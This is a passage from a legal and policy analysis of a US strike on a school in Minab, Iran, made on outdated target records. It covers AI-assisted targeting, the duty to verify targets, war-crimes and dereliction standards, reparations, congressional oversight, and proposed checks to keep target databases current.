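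The software may also perform worse in a place unlike those it was trained on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

An attacker would also have to know the age of two kinds of data. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose its value once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. The target records that the software uses may also be old, and an ordinary test of the software might not reveal this. A system that copied the Minab record correctly and listed the school among naval facilities would have passed any test that compared its output with the database. To catch the mistake, testers would have had to compare the output with the building itself.

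A force that knows its records are old has less excuse for relying on them. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst's claim that the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that staff updated records far more slowly. If the analyst is right, they argue, the continued use of those records raises serious questions about whether US forces met their duty to take precautions.

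The obvious reply is that the treaty requires an attacker to verify the objective, not the AI system that suggested it. If an analyst confirms from new images and other sources that a building is a barracks, the quality of that system hardly matters. Even excellent test results cannot prove what a particular building is.

This reply is sound as long as someone checks each target independently. But once an attacker relies on the software to identify the target, the software's reliability becomes part of the evidence about the target, so an attacker who relies on it more has to know more about it. The ICRC recommends that users never treat an AI system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that they cross-check it against all other intelligence reasonably available.

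A commander in the field cannot audit a commercial program, and the supplier may keep secret how the program works. But the ministry that buys the system can test it and tell users where it fails. The ICRC asks developers to record the limits of their tests and share them with users, including whether they tested a system only in simulations.

Forces may not want to spend the time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the British Army's ASGARD targeting system went from contract in January 2025 to a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. An exercise is a proper place to try out a prototype, but Human Rights Watch worries that forces are also using real battlefields as testing grounds.

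### Can an attacker plead a shortage of time that it created?

Human Rights Watch argues that a force should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then offers as an excuse. Commanders who choose an AI-enabled way of fighting that leaves less time for verification remain responsible for the checks they skipped, because otherwise a force could reduce its legal duties by speeding up.

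The treaty does not settle the point, and the usual definition of "feasible" does not distinguish pressure that the attacker created from pressure that the enemy imposed. Human Rights Watch bases the distinction on legal scholarship, not on a treaty provision or a court judgment. Speed can also be a military advantage, since an enemy with a day's warning can move its missiles or fire them. Nearly every attacker chooses its own pace to some extent, so a rule that disregarded all self-imposed pressure would disregard much of the pressure in war.

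Limited checking is easiest to justify against an incoming missile, because the enemy has set the deadline and a crew with seconds to respond can do little more than confirm that the object is a missile and not an airliner. The force still had time beforehand to test its air-defence software and load civilian flight routes into it, so it is responsible for that preparation. The urgency also ends with the interception. If the commander then orders a strike on the launch base using a file prepared years ago, the air-defence crew's lack of time does not excuse a failure to check the file.

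A surprise attack is harder to judge. The attacker chooses when to strike, but giving up surprise may lead to more deaths and let the enemy escape. Secrecy rules out some checks, such as asking an aid agency whether a clinic is still open or flying a drone low over the site, but not examining satellite images that the force already collects. Delay matters more for some targets. Warships in port may sail within the hour, while a storage building will still be there the next day. An attacker may therefore have a good reason to hit the ships at once but not to hit an unverified storage building in the same wave, unless its contents are about to be moved or used.

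In a planned opening assault, an attacker has the least excuse for failing to verify its targets. It chooses the date, the number of targets and the order of the strikes, and it can check fixed sites for months beforehand. Bloomberg's sources described a late order for the assault on Iran. That may have constrained an analyst who received the target list in the last days of February, but the same government issued the order and employed the analyst. If the duty to verify falls on the whole party to the conflict, the government cannot easily use a deadline it set for its own staff as an excuse.

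If an attacker had to strike first because the enemy was about to attack, the enemy partly set the deadline. That threat would justify haste against the forces about to attack, but not automatically against every building in an old war plan.

These cases support a narrower claim than Human Rights Watch makes. Time pressure should count in the attacker's favour if waiting to check a particular target would have meant losing a real military advantage, but not merely because the attacker had planned a thousand strikes in a day.

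Woodcock and Dorsey warn that protection could weaken gradually without any change to the treaties. If very fast campaigns become normal, reviewers may start to use that pace as the standard for what a reasonable commander would do, and checks that once seemed feasible may come to seem unrealistic.

The ICRC says armed forces "should consider" how to preserve "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points in planning to leave time for thought. This wording makes it advice on how to comply with the law, not a claim that the law requires a pause.

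### Does a cheap check become a compulsory one?

The case for a higher standard rests on the meaning of "feasible". An attacker must carry out any check that is practicable, so software that makes more checks practicable adds to the attacker's duties. A force could once have argued that it had too few analysts to compare thousands of images, but it loses that excuse when a program can compare them overnight.

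Some checks already took little effort. Gbele, citing the lawyer Marko Milanovic, notes that journalists identified the Minab school as civilian from open sources alone, and concludes that such a check looks feasible for a military too. The ICRC has recommended that forces fighting in cities search online sources for information about civilians, and thinks AI can probably help collect and summarise it. It also infers from the duty of constant care that forces developing AI for targeting should consider how to use it specifically to protect civilians, for instance by tracking where they are or recognising protective emblems.

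Suppose a force has 13,000 fixed sites on its target list, and 130 of the records wrongly describe civilian sites as military.

| | No new check | Software screens, people check flagged sites | People check every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that people examine | 0 | 650 | 13,000 |
| Hours of work, at two hours a site | 0 | 1,300 | 26,000 |
| Share of wrong records found | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong records left | 130 | 26 | 13 |

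About 25 analysts could do the full 26,000-hour check in six months. A force with that much time and staff should not be able to use the software as a reason for doing less, because a new tool can make more checks feasible but does not make the older ones less feasible. A force that cannot spare 26,000 hours still has no good excuse for refusing a 1,300-hour check that would remove 104 errors.

The best objection is that a quick check may do harm if it often misses changes and reassures people who would otherwise have looked for themselves. A tool therefore cannot raise the legal standard until the force has good evidence that it works, so the duty to test it applies here too.

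Another objection is that the duty would fall mainly on rich armed forces, which might then avoid buying such tools or switch them off. But the feasibility standard already requires more of forces with more means, and it would be hard to argue that a force did everything feasible if it left a working check switched off. US commanders may face this problem now that Maven has a function that rechecks intelligence.

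### Are the existing rules enough?

Some lawyers would resist turning any of this into specific requirements. Nasu, who teaches law at West Point and was not writing about AI, says an attacker's obligations depend on the military objectives, the information and resources available at the time, and overall battlefield conditions. On this approach, the law requires a reasonable judgment that the building is a military objective but lets the force choose how to reach that judgment, whether with an AI system, a new photograph or a phone call.

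Nasu also cautions that civilian deaths do not by themselves prove that an attacker targeted civilians or failed to take feasible precautions. A sound identification before the attack is the outcome that matters legally, and even a careful one can be wrong.

There are practical reasons to leave the rules general. A treaty that required a particular software check would soon be out of date. Like a fixed age limit for images, it could also protect a careless force that did only the minimum.

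This view partly agrees with the other arguments. Gbele accepts that the legal threshold stays the same and argues only that AI changes what forces must do to meet it. The ICRC wants to build on existing law and add new instruments, operational guidance or policy where particular uses of AI require them. So the disagreement is largely about how much to set out in written rules and guidance before the next war.

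### Does a decision-support system need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, clearly needs such a review, and ICRC (2026) classes these systems as weapons. A program like Maven only recommends targets, and other systems fire on them.

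In 2025 the ICRC said that Article 36 also covers decision-support systems. It treats systems built into weapons as "means" of warfare and systems that influence how forces use weapons as part of the "method". It says states "must" review a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For other AI systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it says only that states "should consider" a review, at least as good practice.

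Legal review would need a limit, because maps, radios and spreadsheets all influence how forces use weapons and nobody expects a review of each one. One workable limit would be to review only systems whose output is likely to affect what a force attacks. This would cover Maven but not a radio. It would arguably also cover the database that supplied the old label for the Minab school, though that database contains no AI.

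Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for systems based on what they do, whatever they are called. The proposal would cover systems that depend on machine learning, carry its particular risks and contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, even with a human in charge. Project Maven and Lavender are listed as examples. The proposal would not cover a conventional target database, even if its outdated records caused the mistakes, because it does not use machine learning.

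A legal review also happens too early to catch a particular outdated record, because reviewers examine a system before it is used, when nobody knows which of its records will be wrong in a future war. They could still insist on helpful features, such as a display of the age of the evidence behind each label. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider how people behave with the software, including their tendency to trust it, and to repeat the review whenever a change alters what the system does. Replacing the language model inside Maven would probably count as such a change.

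The weapons-review requirement in Article 36 binds only parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party but reviews new weapons under its own policy. States seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell how a government classifies decision-support software. A government can leave such software out of its reviews if it concentrates on the word "weapon", but it has more reason to include it if it gives weight to the phrase "method of warfare".

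### What have states agreed on?

States have agreed to keep discussing military AI, but they have not agreed on any binding rule for decision-support systems. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, which summarised states' submissions without committing any of them to a position. That December the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against, and Iran was one of five states that abstained.

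The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American delegates now objected to starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States changed its position shortly before it used AI-assisted targeting on a very large scale in Iran.

The UN talks on military AI took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. They discussed a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, as well as weaker steps such as exchanging information or a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the meeting reached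 no consensus. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for discussion at the General Assembly that autumn. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the talks could lead to a permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance will probably make that difficult.

For the same meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states had put safeguards in place. A moratorium would slow the production of targets but would not correct outdated records such as the one for the Minab school.

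Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. On 21 November 2026, states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on them, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the text was watered down after opposition from the United States and Russia and left open whether future measures would be binding. An agreement limited to weapons that attack without further human intervention would not cover a system whose recommendations a person approves, even after only a brief look.

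The ICRC addresses the age of data in its 2025 submission. It asks developers to design systems so that users can understand "the currency of underlying datasets" and how much weight the software gives them. It also asks for reliable, validated data that covers civilian infrastructure and movements. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep unreliable data out of systems that contribute to the use of force, and criticizes the abstract language about "responsibility" in the declarations states have adopted so far. These recommendations do not bind states, and none of them sets a maximum age for the evidence behind a target.

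## Who answers for a strike made on outdated information?

Asking who is responsible for a strike like the one on Minab can mean asking whether the state broke the law of armed conflict, whether anyone committed a war crime, whether anyone failed in a military duty, or whether the victims will receive anything. Each question has its own test. A state can break the law without any of its officers committing a crime, and it can pay families without admitting wrongdoing.

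### Is an honest mistake a violation?

The rule of distinction limits attacks to military objectives. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks it when its forces attack a school that they sincerely believe is a naval store.

On the stricter view, a strike based on outdated information breaks the law if the target was not actually a military objective, whatever the attacker believed. Just Security describes the obligation as objective in this sense. This fits the way international law usually treats states, which can be responsible for breaking a rule unintentionally. It also holds the side that made the mistake responsible, instead of leaving the victims' families to bear the consequences.

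The United States reads the rule differently. Its *Law of War Manual*, in a passage Kumar quotes, forbids an attack on a school unless "the available information evaluated in good faith" indicates a military objective. On this reading, a reasonable belief held in good faith satisfies the rule, because commanders can act only on what they know at the time. Supporters can also note that the duty to verify requires only feasible checks. Its drafters must have expected some mistakes to remain after a proper check, and it would be odd to treat an attacker who did everything required as a lawbreaker.

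The American test still requires the belief to be reasonable, so a planner who sincerely but carelessly trusted a record would fail it. The two views therefore differ mainly in how they treat attackers who took care.

| What happened | Distinction, strict view | Distinction, good-faith view | Duty to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners check thoroughly but miss a well-hidden school | Breach | No breach | No breach |
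| Planners trust an old record that they could easily have checked | Breach | Probably a breach | Breach |
| Planners check nothing, but the building turns out to be military | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The last row shows why failure to verify is a separate breach. The duty covers what planners do before an attack, so they can breach it even if the target turns out to be lawful.

On the known facts, Minab belongs in the middle row. Just Security treats the failure to verify the school's status as a violation in its own right. Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion in March, after the first press account of the military inquiry, and said the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty International relied on its own evidence that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. According to Kumar, more than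 100 US-based international law experts said in April that the strike had probably violated the law.

The Pentagon could defend itself by citing its own manual, which says that mistakes and accidents that kill civilians do not by themselves violate the duty to take precautions. But the critics base their case on checks that US forces could have made and apparently did not, rather than on the deaths alone. The unpublished inquiry could weaken that case, for example by showing that analysts had studied recent images of the building and misread them.

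An earlier case suggests the two sides may never agree. After a US strike on a mosque in Syria killed 38 people, a UN commission of inquiry found that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, but the United States did not accept fault.

### What have UN bodies found?

In March, a group of UN experts said of the Minab strike that an attack on a school during class hours raised "the most serious concerns" and called for an urgent, independent investigation. A special rapporteur's report to the UN Human Rights Council that month described Minab as the most devastating of the reported incidents and said that deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on schools were grave violations. Neither statement was a finding that a particular state had committed a crime.

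The fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The finding covers Minab and a second strike the same day, which hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission counted at least 178 dead in the two strikes, 22 of them apparently in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the local prosecutor's total.

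"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding is not binding. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers abuses by Iran's government. It asked the United States for information and meetings in June but received no answer, so it had to judge the planners' state of mind without hearing from them.

The mission also concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". Anzalone describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. That is accurate if it means the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but it does not mean the people who aimed them knew it was a school, and a war-crimes case depends on that difference. The mission's own view seems to rest on recklessness, since investigators said US forces had acted recklessly before the strikes, according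 to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

Indiscriminate attack may also be the wrong charge. An indiscriminate attack is one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. The term more naturally describes fire spread across a town than the strike at Minab, where the planners apparently chose one building that they thought was naval. A missile aimed precisely at a school arguably still qualifies, because a school is not a military objective. Even if it does, the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, and Additional Protocol I makes such an attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm.

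Legal commentators soon criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects it as unpersuasive, while Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission needed to say more to make a convincing case. The finding is a good reason to open a criminal investigation, but it can't adequately replace one.

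### When does a mistake become a war crime?

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required state of mind. A planner who believes that a school is a naval store intends to hit the building but does not intend to attack a civilian object. The belief does not have to be reasonable, although a court may doubt that the planner really held it if it is absurd.

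According to Just Security, an error based on old database entries therefore falls well short of the threshold if nobody in the chain knew about the school, and even gross negligence would not meet it.

Others argue that recklessness can be enough. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without justification, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Kumar sets out the authorities for this view. The Red Cross study of customary law describes war crimes as committed "willfully", which it defines as intentionally or recklessly. In a 2003 judgment about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, gave the example of someone who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians but accepts a high and unjustifiable risk of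 doing so.

These authorities do not directly settle a case under the Rome Statute, because the tribunal was interpreting "wilful" in Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute uses "intentionally". Cassese's example also differs from Minab, because anyone who shells a town knows that civilians live there, whereas a planner who trusts an old label may not realise there is any risk.

Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. But she argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, because a court has to infer what people were thinking from what they did. She says the failure at Minab was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that the planners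 at least consciously accepted the risk.

Her general point about evidence is sound, but her conclusion about Minab goes too far on the facts available when she spoke in March. The school was obvious in recent images, which suggests that nobody looked carefully. That is as consistent with negligence as with recklessness. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that somebody recognised the danger.

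The table compares the main standards.

| State of mind | What it would mean at Minab | Rome Statute crime | Crime if recklessness suffices | Dereliction under US military law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A planner knew the building was a school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | A planner knew it might well be civilian and went ahead | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | A planner should have checked but did not see the risk | No | No | Yes, if there was a duty to check |
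| Reasonable mistake | A planner made proper checks and was misled | No | No | No |

Oona Hathaway, a former Pentagon lawyer, and the journalist Azmat Khan argue that many "mistakes" in American strikes come from predictable failures in the system, and that some of these failures could be war crimes under international law. Their argument fits outdated databases, because the agencies had known about the weakness since at least 1999. A prosecutor would still have to find a person who knew enough about the danger, because international courts try individuals rather than departments.

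### What would ignoring a warning change?

According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed database warnings that information about targets in Iran was severely out of date. If that is correct, negligence no longer describes their conduct well. They knew about a risk and took it. The strength of a case against them would depend on what the warnings said:

- A note that the building was now a school would support a charge of intentional attack against anyone who read it, believed it and still approved the strike.
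- A flag on this record saying that its evidence was too old would support recklessness, especially if a new image was easy to get.
- A general message about old Iranian records would be weaker evidence.

Commanders who have only a general warning about errors in a long target list can still be almost certain that striking the whole list will hit a civilian site. Suppose they knew that each of 1,000 targets had a 1% chance of being a civilian site and struck them all. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian site is about 99.996% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Criminal law usually examines a particular attack and what the accused knew about it, so a court might not treat certainty about the list as knowledge about the school. It would be easier to call the decision reckless, since commanders could have rechecked the list or delayed strikes on the doubtful targets.

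Kumar also points out that the strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. She argues that if US forces had prepared no list of protected sites for Minab, striking the town at all that morning may have been reckless.

The second missile raises a similar issue, because officers who saw that the first had hit a school and could have stopped the second would have known they were attacking a school. Just Security says investigators should establish whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. Survivors remember only seconds between the missiles, so there was probably no time to reassess it.

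Senior officers can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes. Just Security says a commander must have known of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but military commanders can be liable if they should have known. This lower standard may not help a prosecutor much, because a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake by the planners would not be one.

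The International Criminal Court would normally need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council to try a case, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. The United States could veto a referral. The US war crimes statute covers murder and intentional injury of civilians but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. US military law has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors would have to charge ordinary offences such as murder. The military also takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. It declined to call the Kunduz hospital strike a war crime, saying the term usually covers intentional acts.

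### Dereliction of duty

Just Security considers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice a more realistic basis for prosecution. It makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor must show that:

1. the accused had a duty;
2. the accused knew about it, or should have known given his or her position and training; and
3. the accused failed to perform it, either wilfully or through negligence.

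The offence does not require proof that the accused meant to hit a school. It also suits the facts better than murder does, because the wrong is failing to update or check a record.

Finding the right person to charge would be difficult. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note may have done the job properly, and the people who maintained the database may never have seen the note. Later reviewers approved the old label, but each may have had a duty to check only part of the file. Commanders who bypassed the warnings are the most likely candidates, but US targeting rules let them waive some checks, and doing so is not in itself dereliction. A prosecutor would have to show that they had no authority to waive this check or were negligent in waiving it.

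Just Security's analysis describes the legal review at Minab as a systemic failure more than an individual one, but prosecutors can use Article 92 only if they can tie a failure to an individual. That becomes harder as more people share the blame.

Another obstacle is that military prosecutors usually have only five years to bring such a charge. A failure to act on the note in 2019 would probably be too old to prosecute, though a failure to recheck the record in 2026 would not. Article 92 also covers only uniformed service members, so it could not be used to charge a civilian analyst at the DIA, the defense secretary or an employee of Palantir, which denies responsibility for the data in its software.

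The use of AI systems could mean that more people have a duty to take precautions. Bo says that platforms of this kind let military planners choose which datasets to use and include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. In her view, failing to configure these settings properly would itself breach the duty. The officer who set up the system might then be more at fault than the one who approved the target. But a prosecutor would have to show that the version Central Command used had these functions and that someone was responsible for turning them on.

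Past cases suggest that discipline is more likely than a trial. The CIA disciplined employees after the embassy bombing, and the military imposed what Kumar calls minimal disciplinary measures after Kunduz.

### The duty to investigate

Under Rule 158 of the Red Cross study, states must investigate credible allegations that their forces committed war crimes and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's own rules also require commanders to report and investigate possible violations. A credible allegation is enough to require an inquiry, so the Pentagon could not wait for proof of a crime before opening one.

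The inquiry opened in March under Army Regulation 15-6 is administrative, so it can establish facts and recommend action but cannot convict anyone. An official told the broadcaster NPR that it would examine "how this mistake happened" and confirm that the dead were civilians. The official was assuming that the strike was a mistake, which is one of the things a criminal investigation would have to establish.

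Human Rights Watch wanted a wider inquiry from the start. On 7 March, it said that investigators should ask whether those responsible should have known that the school was there and full of children before midday. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council on 27 March that the United States should investigate the strike as a war crime. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, doubts that the administrative inquiry will consider the question, because earlier inquiries, including those on Belgrade and Baghuz, focused on the rules of engagement.

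The general leading the inquiry comes from outside the chain of command involved in the strike, which gives the inquiry some independence. But the same department appointed the general and controls publication of the findings. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has called for an independent investigation. An outside body would be more credible, but without American cooperation it would lack the target file, the logs and the warnings, which the UN mission also lacked.

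### What do victims receive?

A state that violates the law of armed conflict owes full reparation, which includes compensation and rehabilitation. The UN mission called on the United States to provide it. In practice this duty does little for a family in Minab, because it is owed mainly to other states. Iran's government would have to pursue the claim, and the United States has not accepted that it violated the law. American courts are also largely closed to foreigners harmed in combat.

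The United States has sometimes made *ex gratia* payments, which are voluntary and made without admitting wrongdoing. Kumar notes that they are not meant to meet international standards for compensation. They can reach a family sooner than a legal claim would, but the Pentagon decides whether to pay and how much, and a family has no right to appeal.

The embassy bombing shows that a larger settlement is possible. The United States paid an average of roughly $200,000 per person killed or injured. Airwars counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at Minab, so payments at the same rate, without adjusting for inflation, would total about $50 million. The annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July authorises $1.15 trillion, so cost is not much of an obstacle. But China had far more diplomatic influence in Washington than the families in Minab have.

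Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon's targeting practices for Minab, argues in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. A tort is a wrong for which a person can claim compensation without a criminal conviction. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, just as someone who injures another person can face both prosecution and a claim for damages under domestic law. Crootof argues that this liability would make compensation more likely and give states a reason to prevent harm.

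Her proposal especially suits strikes based on outdated records. A family can usually prove that a missile killed a child, but not that an analyst neglected a database, because the evidence is secret. Compensation without fault would mean the family didn't have to prove neglect. It would also cover mistakes made despite care, on which the two views of distinction disagree. A state that had to pay for every such error would have a financial reason to check its records before a war.

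Crootof's proposal faces three serious objections. A rich state might treat the payments as a price for carelessness, and $50 million would hardly deter the Pentagon. A government might also pay quickly to avoid explaining what went wrong. Finally, states would have to agree to the system, and those that fight most often have the least incentive to do so. The first two objections are reasons to keep investigations and prosecutions as well, which the proposal allows. The third is harder to answer, though a state could adopt the principle unilaterally for strikes by its own forces.

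### Can Congress force an answer?

Members of Congress have asked repeatedly for information about Minab. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the Pentagon would investigate a possible war crime, and 46 Democratic senators separately asked Hegseth whether his department was following the rules meant to prevent such crimes. On 13 July, more than two dozen senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the inquiry's findings within a week. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the senators wanted a public version of the findings, a briefing for Congress and a plan to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing.

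Eleven days later, Kaine (2026) sent Hegseth seven questions and asked for answers by 14 August. He asked when the report would appear, where it was in the review process, who still had to approve it and by what criteria. His other three questions concerned the analyst's warning: how analysts can formally report concerns about a target, how the department reviews a target after someone raises a concern, and why the school stayed on the list for years.

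The answers to those three questions would affect who is to blame. If analysts had no workable way to get a concern such as the 2019 note to the people who kept the target record, the officials who designed and ran the system are more at fault than any individual reviewer.

The Pentagon does not have to answer a letter from senators, however many sign it. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and Congress can set a legal deadline for a report or withhold money until it arrives. These steps normally need majority support. Human Rights Watch has asked for a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants and on AI's role in choosing targets. Journalists and campaigners can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can withhold properly classified material.

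Congress can impose conditions through the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for 2027 in early June, after heated debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) reports that the full House passed it by 216 votes to 212 in July. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and had not become law at that date. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the House and the Senate. The text also contains the year's intelligence bill, so Congress could use one act to set requirements for both the agencies that keep target records and the commands that use them.

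The wording of any such requirement would matter, because a law that only requires an office to exist can leave it with almost nobody to do the work. Congress had already written the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law, but Hegseth's department still cut most of the civilian-harm workforce. Congress could instead set a minimum number of staff, or hold back part of the defense secretary's budget until the department fills the posts.

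## What checks would keep a target list current?

Congress could use the annual defence bill to require specific checks on target records, and the Pentagon could adopt most of them by order. The table lists seven checks in the order they would apply to a record, from an analyst's first doubt to the flight of the missile.

| Check | Known failure it addresses | Who has proposed it, or the nearest existing rule |
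|---|---|---|
| Link the databases, so that an analyst's doubt suspends the record | The 2019 note on Minab | Targeting experts cited by The Decoder want the link |
| Show the date of the underlying evidence | Repeated approvals of an old label | The Red Cross committee asks for this in AI systems |
| Set expiry dates by type of site | Old records still in use | Cut-off dates that each US command sets for itself |
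| Make vetting compulsory before a planned campaign | Optional vetting before the war with Iran | The Joint Staff advises it for riskier targets |
| Compare every target with protected sites automatically | A search of databases that shared one error, in Belgrade | Targeting experts cited by The Decoder |
| Take fresh images shortly before launch | Seven-year-old imagery at Minab | A 90-day limit for estimates of civilian harm |
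| Keep the power to abort or redirect later weapons | A second missile at Minab | The legal duty to cancel an attack on a civilian site |

### Suspending a record when someone doubts it

Suppose a shipping analyst notices a playground in the walled compound. Under the 2016 standards, the analyst sends a data change request, and the compound stays on the target list until the responsible organisation acts. With automatic suspension, the compound would come off the list at once and return only after the organisation had answered the doubt in writing, using evidence newer than the doubt. The CIA officer who questioned the Belgrade target in 1999 could then have stopped the strike without having to find the right person in Naples to listen to him.

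The extra work looks manageable. If analysts questioned 2% of a 13,000-target list each year, the organisation would have 260 records to resolve, which would take one person about 13 weeks at two hours each. Some doubts would be mistaken, and a commander would lose a valid target for a few days, so the organisation would need a deadline for resolving each doubt and a faster procedure in wartime.

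Connecting the databases is harder. CSIS notes that many military sensors and platforms use custom data formats that do not easily work together. Secrecy is another obstacle. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command increasingly restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share, under powers normally reserved for highly sensitive information. One source complained that this "siloing" stops staff from covering each other's weaknesses. A link could still work if it showed only that someone doubts a record, so that people without clearance to read the reason would know to stop and ask.

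### Dating the evidence

Each claim in a record would need its own date, because the evidence for one may be older than the evidence for another. For the compound, the display might show an image from this morning as evidence of its location and an image from 2012 as evidence of its function. If nobody can trace the evidence for a function, the display should give the date as unknown, and the software should treat the record as expired.

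According to Just Security's reading of US doctrine, targeting officers must already review intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept a code inherited from a database. Without the date of the evidence, officers can't easily tell that they are relying on an inherited code.

Filling in a new database field for old records is harder than adding the field, because staff would have to trace each function code to its original source. For some records they would fail, and those failures would show which sites need to be reviewed first.

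### How often should staff recheck a site?

An expiry date should depend on how likely the site is to have changed since the last evidence. Call the yearly rate at which military sites of a given type pass into civilian use λ, and the number of years since the last evidence *t*. In a short period Δ*t*, the chance that a site stays military is about 1 − λΔ*t*. The chance that it stays military throughout *t* years is the product of all the short periods, which approaches e^(−λ*t*) as the periods get shorter. The chance that it has changed is therefore

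1 − e^(−λ*t*).

At an illustrative rate of 1% a year, the chance that a site has passed into civilian use after seven years is 1 − e^(−0.07), or 6.8%. On a list of 1,000 such sites, that would be about 68.

To find the review interval, a command chooses the largest chance of change it will accept, *q*, and solves for *t*:

*t* = −ln(1 − *q*) / λ.

With *q* at 0.5% and λ at 1%, *t* is 0.501 years, so staff need fresh evidence every six months. A site reaches the 0.5% risk just before its review. If reviews are spread evenly over the year, the average site has three-month-old evidence and a risk of about 0.25%. A command that wanted only to keep the average risk at 0.5% could check each site once a year.

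The interval varies a great deal with λ. The rates below are invented to show how much.

| Type of site | Yearly rate of change (λ) | Longest interval for a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Military runway | 0.1% | 5 years |
| Store inside a remote base | 0.5% | 1 year |
| Ordinary building at the edge of a base | 1% | 6 months |
| Former military building in a growing town | 5% | 5 weeks |

A command could also accept less risk where a mistake would kill more people. A two-storey block that might hold a hundred children should be checked more often than a fuel tank with the same λ.

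Checking 13,000 sites every six months, at two hours a check, would take 52,000 hours a year, or about 25 full-time analysts. Checking runways every five years instead would free some of those analysts to check buildings in towns.

The formula assumes that the record was right when someone last checked it, which was not true of the Belgrade target. It also assumes a constant rate of change. In a war, families who lose their homes may move into an empty barracks within days, so λ can rise just when analysts are busiest. Once someone has reported a change at a site, as the analyst did at Minab in 2019, the average rate for similar sites no longer applies to it.

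### What is known about the rate of change?

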